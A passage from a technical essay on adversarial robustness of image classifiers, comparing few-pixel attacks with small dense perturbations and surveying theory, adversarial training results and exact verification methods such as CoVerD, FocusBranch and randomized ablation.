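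The group ran the randomized search 1,000 times, with up to 2,000 steps per run, and abandoned runs that strayed from the path. Many runs failed, and the group found no solution with ten pixels. This is evidence about their search method and does not show that ten pixels are too few. Matching ten scores exactly is much harder than changing the label to 3, which only requires the score for 3 to be the highest.

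The number of classes is a poor predictor of the smallest change that alters a label. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so by this argument an attack could need to change a hundred times as many coordinates. Yet the attack by Cinà and colleagues, which can target any wrong class, needed to change a median of five colour values on both datasets. Unlike the method of Shamir's group, it also kept every value within its permitted range.

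### What a limited range changes

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* states that its coordinates can take any real value, so its analysis does not apply directly to images. The effect is clearest in a linear classifier that returns the class with the highest score. If one coordinate rises without limit, the class with the largest weight on it eventually gets the highest score, and if it falls without limit, the class with the smallest weight does. With ten classes and random weights, any given class has the largest or smallest weight on about a fifth of the coordinates. Changing a single coordinate is therefore almost always enough to reach any class, but we can infer little from this about the boundaries near actual images.

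In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) make the same objection with a calculation. Let every coordinate of the input lie between −1 and 1, let every weight be at most 1/√n in size, and let the score be at least 1. Changing k coordinates by up to s each moves the score by at most ks/√n, so reaching the boundary requires

k × s ≥ √n.

For n = 3,072, an attack on two coordinates must move at least one by 28 or more, although the permitted range is only 2 long. If all values stay within the range, at least 28 coordinates must change. For linear classifiers, this also shows how the number of changed coordinates trades off against the size of the changes, a question Shamir's group left open. Halving the permitted change doubles the minimum number of coordinates.

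In the bounded-range theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, the number of coordinates also grows in proportion to √n when the classes are spread widely enough over the cube. However, the theorem does not guarantee that the attacker can choose the new class.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) notes that if pixel values stay between 0 and 1, the squared length of a one-pixel change is at most the number of colour channels. MNIST images are greyscale, so a change to 11 pixels is at most √11, or about 3.3, long. In the MNIST network that Shamir's later group attacked, the nearest boundary was 1.01 away on average. By the flat-boundary formula, an attack confined to 11 random pixels would have to travel about 8.5 to reach it. The networks differ, and a good choice of pixels would shorten the distance, but an arbitrary set of 11 pixels would probably fail in most cases unless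 their values could go outside the range from 0 to 1.

Shamir's group also claim that adversarial training cannot remove adversarial examples that change only a few coordinates, because it changes neither the number of classes nor the network's piecewise linearity. The claim is plausible if coordinates can take any value, but it doesn't follow in pixel space, because training could move the boundary far enough that the necessary values fall outside the cube.

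The group names median filters, which replace each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, as a possible exception. A median is a continuous, piecewise linear function of the pixel values, although the group describes such filters as usually discontinuous. A better reason the filter might help is that it limits the influence of extreme values. In a window of nine pixels, changing one pixel can move the median no further than the next value in sorted order, however extreme the new value is. An attacker would have to change five pixels in the same window to move its median freely.

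### Bounded pixels and Euclidean changes in later work

When coordinates must stay between 0 and 1, the smallest number that can change a label can be computed exactly for a linear classifier with two classes. Each coordinate can lower the lead in score by a certain maximum before it reaches 0 or 1. The answer is the number of these maximums, added from the largest down, needed to exceed the lead. For the earlier classifier with weights of ±1 and a score of 50, if every colour value is 0.5, each value can lower the score by at most 0.5. The attack therefore has to change about 100 values, spread over at least 34 pixels. Without the limits, changing one value by a little more than 50 would be enough.

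*FocusBranch* (2026) uses a calculation of this kind to prove that a network withstands all changes to a given number of pixels. It replaces the network's lead with a linear lower bound and calculates how much the most influential pixels could reduce that bound within their ranges. If the bound stays positive, no allowed change can alter the label. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (2025) also seeks guarantees for changes to a few pixels with bounded values. Both methods account for the limits on pixel values, which the 2019 argument ignores, but they handle one image and one network at a time and don't provide a general rule.

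For Euclidean distance, later theory relies on a different property of networks, which is that a linear score with random weights w typically has a size of only about ‖w‖₂‖x‖₂/√n. The flat-boundary formula divides this by ‖w‖₂, so the boundary is about ‖x‖₂/√n away, or 1.8% of the length of a CIFAR-10 image. Daniely and Schacham proved that, apart from a logarithmic factor, most ReLU networks with random weights have a boundary this close to most inputs, provided each layer is much narrower than the one before.

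Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to random ReLU networks of fixed depth with a wide range of layer widths in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. They showed that these networks are nearly linear over a fairly large ball around the input, so a step along the gradient flips the sign of the score. They also proved that the result fails for very deep random networks, whose output is almost constant.

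These theorems cover networks with random weights, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear in the same way. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They rescaled the digits to a length of 28, so that ‖x‖₂/√n was 1. For most of the 1,000 digits they tested, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original.

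## Few-pixel changes compared with small changes to every pixel

When a change to one pixel alters an image's label, the decision boundary is at most 1.73 away from that image in L2. How the same classifier responds to a slight change in every pixel depends on both this distance and how the influence on the score is spread over the pixels. Two linear classifiers can have boundaries at the same L2 distance from an image, yet one can be more vulnerable to changes in a few pixels and the other to small changes in every pixel.

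### Equal distance, opposite weaknesses

Suppose both classifiers take CIFAR-10 images and give one image a lead of 3 for the correct class. In the even classifier, each of the 3,072 weights is 0.05 in size. In the concentrated classifier, the three colour values of a single pixel have weights of 1.6 and all other weights are zero. The two lists of weights have the same Euclidean length, because 0.05 × √3,072 and 1.6 × √3 are both 2.77. The flat-boundary formula gives both the same L2 distance, 3/2.77 = 1.08.

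| | Even classifier | Concentrated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance to the boundary | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| L∞ distance | 0.0195 (5 of 255 levels) | 0.625 (159 levels) |
| Pixels needed, at full range | 20 | 1 |
| Wrong labels in Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

A dense change of five levels is enough for the even classifier, but changing one pixel over its full range lowers its lead by only 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, so an attacker needs at least 20 pixels. In the concentrated classifier, one pixel can do it if all three of its values have room to move by 0.625 in the right direction. (A mid-grey pixel doesn't have that much room, and then no change inside the cube can alter the label.)

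An attack at the usual L∞ limit of 8/255 changes the even classifier's label but not the concentrated one's. A one-pixel attack changes only the concentrated classifier's label. Both classifiers keep their labels under an attack at the usual L2 limit of 0.5, and tests with random noise don't distinguish them either.

For any linear classifier at L2 distance r, the L∞ distance is r/√N, where

N = (|w₁| + … + |w_D|)² / (w₁² + … + w_D²)

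is the effective number of colour values that share the influence. It is 3,072 for the even classifier and 3 for the concentrated one.

### What a one-pixel flip reveals

A one-pixel change that flips the classification is evidence of concentrated influence only if the boundary is not very close. If the boundary is flat and lies at L2 distance r, a change to one pixel, which is at most √3 long, can cross it only if that pixel's squared weights make up at least r²/3 of the total for all pixels. The average pixel's share is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

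Paiton and colleagues found a distance of about 0.1 for ordinary networks. At that distance, a pixel with a share of 0.33% is enough to flip an image, and many pixels could have that share in a network that doesn't rely on any particular pixel. In the adversarially trained network, a typical distance was about 0.8. If the boundary is flat, a pixel needs a share of at least 21% to flip an image at that distance, which is more than 200 times the average share.

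The same reasoning gives a rough prediction for attacks on a few colour values. If every value has equal influence, each full-range change reduces the L2 distance to the boundary, r, by 1/√D, so the attacker has to change about r√D values. With r = 0.1 and D = 3,072, that is six. At this distance, equal weights require the most changes, as long as the values have room to move. The attack σ-zero needed a median of five values on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

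The agreement may be partly luck. Six full-range changes have a combined L2 length of 2.4, and nobody has shown that the boundary stays flat over 24 times the distance at which Paiton's group located it. But the calculation does show that a boundary 0.1 away in L2 is close enough to explain why changing so few values suffices, without assuming that ordinary networks have a special weakness to single-pixel changes.

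The ordinary networks that Su and colleagues attacked were probably vulnerable to one-pixel changes on a quarter to a third of the images. Dense changes would probably have worked on nearly every image, including most of those that survived the one-pixel attack.

### What a guarantee in one norm covers

A fourth measure, L1, adds up the absolute changes to all colour values. A full-range change to one colour pixel has an L1 size of up to 3, compared with √3 in L2 and 1 in L∞. A guarantee for one of these measures covers a one-pixel change only if the change fits within its limit:

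| Guaranteed limit for a CIFAR-10 image | One-pixel changes covered |
|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | Up to 8 levels in each colour value |
| L2, 0.5 | Up to 73 levels in all three values, or 127 in one |
| L2, 1.73 | All |
| L1, 7.84 | All, and all two-pixel changes |

The usual L2 guarantee therefore does not cover most of the changes made by a one-pixel attack. The successful changes in the experiments by Su's group had an average length of at least 0.84.

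A successful one-pixel change of length ℓ proves that the L2 distance to the class boundary is at most ℓ. This bound is loose, since ℓ is usually close to 1 and the distance in an ordinary network is around 0.1. The corresponding L∞ bound is the largest change to any of the pixel's three values. On CIFAR-10 that averages around half the full range, which is far too large to show whether changes of 8/255 can succeed.

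Surviving every one-pixel change is even weaker evidence that the boundary is far away. If the even classifier's lead is 0.16 instead of 3, no one-pixel change can alter the label, because it can reduce the lead by at most 0.15. But the boundary is only 0.058 away in L2, and shifting every colour value by about a quarter of one brightness level is enough to reach it.

For linear classifiers, this example is close to the worst possible. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* works out the convex hull of all changes to at most t pixels, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. Each colour value moves some fraction of the way to its limit, 0 or 1. A change belongs to the hull if the largest fractions in each pixel add up to at most t. A linear score reaches its lowest value over the hull at one of the original few-pixel changes, so if none of those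 changes alters a linear classifier's prediction, no change in the hull does either.

The hull contains changes to every pixel, but only very small ones. With t = 1 and 1,024 pixels, every colour value can move 1/1,024 of the way to its limit, which is at most a quarter of a brightness level. With t = 20, the fraction is 20/1,024 = 0.0195, which is exactly the L∞ distance of the even classifier.

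Even if no one-pixel change alters a neural network's classification of an image, the class boundary can be arbitrarily close to that image in L2, L1 or L∞. The network's class regions are not convex, so the boundary can approach the image in a direction that combines two or more pixels without reaching any image that differs from the original in only one pixel.

### A task where the two kinds of robustness exclude each other

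Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that, on some tasks, a classifier can't be robust to both few-pixel changes and small changes to every pixel. They measured few-pixel changes with the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all values, so large changes to a few values can have a smaller L1 norm than small changes to every value.

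Their task has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong input x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each of the other d inputs is weak and is drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. With α = 3 and d = 3,072, η is only 0.054, so a single weak input is almost useless, but the sign of the sum of all d weak inputs gives the right class 99.87% of the time.

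A classifier that uses only x₀ withstands every L∞ change below 1, but an L1 change slightly larger than 1 can flip its output, because the attacker can apply the whole change to x₀. A classifier that adds up the weak inputs resists L1 changes better and L∞ changes worse. The sum is about 166 on average, and an L1 attacker would have to cancel all of it. An L∞ attacker can shift each weak input by only 2η, or 0.108, to give the weak inputs exactly the distribution of the other class.

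According to their theorem, every classifier for this task has an average error rate of at least 50% over L∞ changes of size 2η and L1 changes of size 2, which is no better than guessing. The L1 change can reverse x₀ in an example of class +1, and the L∞ change can shift all the weak inputs upwards in an example of class −1. Both examples then have an x₀ that points to −1 and weak inputs that point to +1, with the same probabilities, so no classifier can tell them apart, and any label it gives is wrong for one of the two classes.

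The theorem assumes that the evidence consists of one strong input and many weak ones, and that each attack is just large enough to reverse one kind of input. Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that photographs have this structure, but they suspect that networks learn superficial statistics with similar properties.

### Training against one norm and testing against another

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained separate networks against L∞ changes of up to 4/255 and L1 changes of up to 2,000/255, or 7.84. The L1 limit allows two pixels to change over their full range, or every colour value to change by about two thirds of a brightness level.

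After L∞ training, the network withstood L∞ attacks on 71.0% of 1,000 test images but withstood both L∞ and L1 attacks on only 16.4%. More than half of the images were therefore safe from the dense L∞ changes but not from the L1 changes. L1 training gave much better protection against the other kind of attack. That network withstood L1 attacks on 66.2% of images, L∞ attacks on 53.4%, and both on 53.1%, so almost every image that survived the L∞ attack also survived the L1 attack. Both attacks succeeded on every image against an ordinary network.

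The unequal limits may explain part of the asymmetry. An L∞ change of 4/255 has an L2 length of at most 0.87, while an L1 change of 7.84 can reach 2.8 if it is concentrated on a few values. L1 training therefore covers some much longer changes. Other limits might give a different result, and I would not conclude from these two networks that robustness to sparse changes generally brings robustness to dense ones.

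Training on both kinds of change at once, using whichever was worse for each image, raised the share of images that withstood both attacks to 61.1%. That is about five points below the 66.2% that would be possible if the two did not conflict. The network had fitted its training set perfectly, even under attack, so the shortfall came from imperfect generalization to new images.

After this joint training, an image's sensitivity to one kind of change was a good indicator of its sensitivity to the other, whereas it was a poor indicator after L∞ training alone. The average accuracy over the two attacks was 64.1% and the accuracy against both was 61.1%, so only about 6% of images withstood exactly one kind. If the two kinds of robustness were independent, about 46% would have done so.

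MNIST was harder, although its images are simpler. The limits there were 0.3 in L∞, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1. A network trained against L2 changes withstood L∞ attacks on only 0.4% of digits. One trained against L∞ changes withstood L2 attacks on 11.3%, slightly more than the 8.5% for an ordinary network. The sizes of the changes also matter here, since an L∞ change of 0.3 to all 784 pixels has an L2 length of 8.4, about four times the limit used in L2 training.

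The L∞-trained network's defense worked only against small changes spread across many pixels. Its first layer contained filters that ignored pixel values below about 0.3. Most pixels in an image of a digit are black, and an L∞ attack could not raise them above this threshold. An attack that changes a few pixels from black to white easily exceeds the threshold.

The same filters can make a network look safer than it is. Below the threshold the slope is zero, so an attack that follows gradients fails. Tramèr and Boneh found the problem by using attacks that rely only on the labels the network outputs. A network they had trained against all three kinds of change appeared to resist L1 and L2 attacks, but these label-based attacks cut its accuracy against all three to about 50%.

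An attacker can also mix the two kinds of change, for example by using half of the L∞ limit and half of the L1 limit. Against a linear classifier, half of each change lowers the lead by half as much, so the mixture can't do more damage than the better of the two alone. The jointly trained CIFAR-10 network behaved almost like this, with accuracy falling only from 61.1% to 58.0% under mixed attacks. Mixing L∞ changes with small rotations and shifts was more damaging, lowering the accuracy of a network trained on both from 65.7% to 56.0%.

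### Training against few-pixel changes

L1 is an imperfect substitute for counting changed pixels (L0). *Sparse-PGD* (2024) points out that changes within an L1 limit are usually, but not necessarily, sparse, and argues for working with L0 directly.

Limiting changes to a few pixels makes adversarial training harder. The usual stepwise search works well when the set of permitted changes is convex. The set of one-pixel changes is not convex, because halfway between a change to one pixel and a change to another lies a change to both. The search must also determine which pixels to alter and how far to move them. Even for L1, the steepest step alters only one colour value, so Tramèr and Boneh designed an attack that updates many values at once.

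*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that strong L0 attacks take more steps than attacks in other norms, so every round of training requires more computation. Shortening the search can make training unstable through catastrophic overfitting, where a network withstands only the short search it trains against. The paper's remedy for this instability is to smooth the loss.

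A comparison in *FocusBranch* indicates what L0 training can achieve. It uses two fully connected MNIST networks with the same 1,000 neurons, one of which is an L0-trained version of the other. The researchers used σ-zero to search for few-pixel attacks on 100 digits, then tried to prove that the remaining digits were safe.

| Up to five pixels changed | Starting network | After L0 training |
|---|---|---|
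| Correctly classified digits | 99 | 100 |
| Digits with a known attack | 31 | 30 |
| Digits proved safe | 47 | 61 |

L0 training hardly changed the number of successful attacks, but it allowed proofs for 14 more digits. At six pixels, attacks succeeded on 40 digits in both networks, while the number of proofs rose from 13 to 29. The training made the network easier to analyse, but the attack results show no clear gain in few-pixel robustness.

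The starting network may have had little room for improvement because it appears to be the one that earlier verification papers call "6×200 PGD", a name that indicates L∞ adversarial training. The L0 training also followed a method for making networks easy to verify, so one aimed at strong attacks might give different results.

### Proving that no few pixels change a label

An attack can miss the pixels that would change the label, so proving that an image is safe requires a verifier. This program computes a guaranteed lower bound on the correct class's lead when a given set of pixels can take any values. A positive bound proves that changing those pixels cannot change the label. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the bound may be lower than the smallest possible lead.

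One could run the verifier on every possible set of t pixels. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and the number of ways to choose four of them is

784 × 783 × 782 × 781 / 24 ≈ 1.56 × 10¹⁰.

If checking each set of four pixels takes 16 milliseconds, eight graphics processors would need about a year to check every set in one image. The number of sets grows more than a hundredfold with each of the next two pixels, to 2.4 × 10¹² for five pixels and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ for six.

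If no change to a given set of 34 pixels can alter the label, then no change to any four of them can either, so a single successful run checks 46,376 sets of four. Checking the whole image this way requires a collection of larger sets in which every four pixels appear together at least once. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design and its sets blocks.

The smallest interesting example has seven points and seven blocks of three. If the points are numbered from 1 to 7 around a circle, the blocks are {1, 2, 4} and its six shifts around the circle. Each of the 21 pairs of points lies in exactly one block, so checking seven blocks replaces checking 21 pairs.

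Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, built much larger coverings for images. They start from a finite geometry, a collection of points and flat subspaces in which any t points lie in a common flat. They then assign each pixel to a random point, and the pixels whose points lie on the same flat form a block. The blocks differ in size, but their number stays small.

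They describe one run in detail, for an MNIST digit, a fully connected network and four changed pixels:

1. The program, called CoVerD, tries out random sets of each size. Sets of 34 pixels pass 94% of the time, while sets of 41 pass only 66% of the time.
2. It compares possible coverings. One has 292,561 blocks with an average of 34 pixels, another has 137,561 blocks with an average of 41. It chooses the one with more blocks, because so many of the larger blocks would fail that the total time would be longer.
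3. It runs the verifier on each block. When a block fails, it covers that block with smaller ones, for example of 28 pixels instead of 34, and tries again.
4. If a block has shrunk to four pixels and still fails, an exact but slow solver decides whether those four can alter the label. In this run that never became necessary.

The proof took 659,326 verifier runs and about 23 minutes on eight graphics processors, plus a minute of planning. Checking every set of four pixels would have taken about 24,000 times as many runs.

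Because its solver is exact, the method eventually either proves that an image is safe or finds an adversarial example, but this can take a long time. In a harder set of tests with five and six pixels, it finished within five hours in 73% of cases. On a small CIFAR-10 network, proving an image safe for three pixels took an average of 5.8 million verifier runs, only about 30 times fewer than the number of possible three-pixel sets.

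### Tighter bounds and longer reach

When CoVerD checks a block of 34 pixels, it allows all 34 to change at once, even though the attacker may change only four. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* avoids this inefficiency by counting only the t most damaging pixels in each block, where t is the number of pixels the attacker may change.

Suppose, for example, that three pixels can lower a score by at most 11.55, 3 and 1.4, and two of them may change. The true worst case is 11.55 + 3 = 14.55. Letting all three change gives 15.95. If the hull is replaced with a simpler shape that keeps the condition on the fractions but drops the limits on pixel values, the attacker could put the whole change into the strongest pixel and lower the score by 2 × 11.55 = 23.1.

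Volume is a poor guide to which changes are dangerous. In high dimensions, the simpler shape has almost the same volume as the hull, but it gave much worse results in the paper's tests because its sharp corners stick out so far.

Counting only the worst t pixels made CoVerD about three times faster on its hardest cases. Without the coverings, the same calculation could not prove any CIFAR-10 image safe from even a one-pixel change. An exact method found that 61 of 70 correctly classified images were safe. The other nine, or 13%, are an exact count of the vulnerable images for that small network, whereas an attack's success rate gives only a lower bound. The percentage is rough because the sample had only 70 images.

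*FocusBranch* adds the option of requiring only some of the changed pixels, rather than all of them, to lie inside a block. For five changed pixels on an MNIST digit, for example, it can split the problem into 784 cases, one for each pixel that might be among the five, with the other four anywhere. If the verifier succeeds in all 784, it has covered every set of five. If a case fails, the program specifies another changed pixel and continues from there. It estimates beforehand whether this method or a covering design will be faster.

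For the smallest MNIST network, with 384 neurons, the average proof for five pixels took 5.4 seconds. Across 13 networks, adding up the published counts gives the following results for images that the network classified correctly and for which no attack was known:

| Pixels changed | Cases tried | Proved safe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
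| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |

For five-pixel changes, CoVerD with the tighter calculation proved 375 of the same 740 cases, and CoVerD without it proved 100. Each method had half an hour per image.

Most of these cases are handwritten digits or small greyscale pictures of clothing. The CIFAR-10 test covered ten images, and the network classified nine correctly. Four of the nine had a known attack that changed at most three pixels, and the program proved four of the other five safe, in about five minutes each. The largest network in the study had 34,688 neurons, far fewer than the first layer of a ResNet-50. Exact few-pixel proofs are still far from possible for the networks people use on photographs.

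### Voting over partly hidden images

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) describes a method that classifies many copies of an image, each with most of its pixels hidden at random, and returns the most common label. The method does not involve analysing the network.

A changed pixel can influence a vote only if it is visible in that copy. Suppose each copy shows 45 of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels. If an attacker changes eight pixels, about 62% of the copies show none of them, and the votes from those copies stay the same. The attacker can switch at most the other 38%. A label that had more than 88% of the votes therefore keeps more than half of them, whichever eight pixels the attacker changes and whatever their new colours.

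In general, with D pixels of which k are visible, t changed pixels can affect a share

Δ = 1 − C(D − t, k) / C(D, k)

of the votes, and the label is safe if its share exceeds ½ + Δ. With 45 visible pixels, this can cover at most 11 changed pixels, because with 12 the attacker reaches more than half of the copies. Showing fewer pixels extends the guarantee but makes each copy harder to recognize.

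The method scales to large networks because its proof doesn't depend on their internal structure. Levine and Feizi report a median guarantee against changes to eight pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet. By comparison, σ-zero needed to change a median of only five colour values on an ordinary ImageNet network. A competing method from the same year, which adds random noise instead of hiding pixels, guaranteed four pixels on MNIST and one on ImageNet.

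Actual attacks on the MNIST classifier needed a median of 31 pixels, so its true robustness is between eight and 31. The previous best defence had withstood 22. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell by about 2.3%.

The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the underlying network, which may still change its label when a single pixel changes if it is given the whole image. Each classification requires running the network many times. There are too many ways of hiding pixels to try them all, so the program estimates the vote shares from a random sample, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

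It also covers only few-pixel changes. If an attacker moves every pixel by one brightness level, every copy contains altered pixels, so Δ equals 1 and no majority is large enough.
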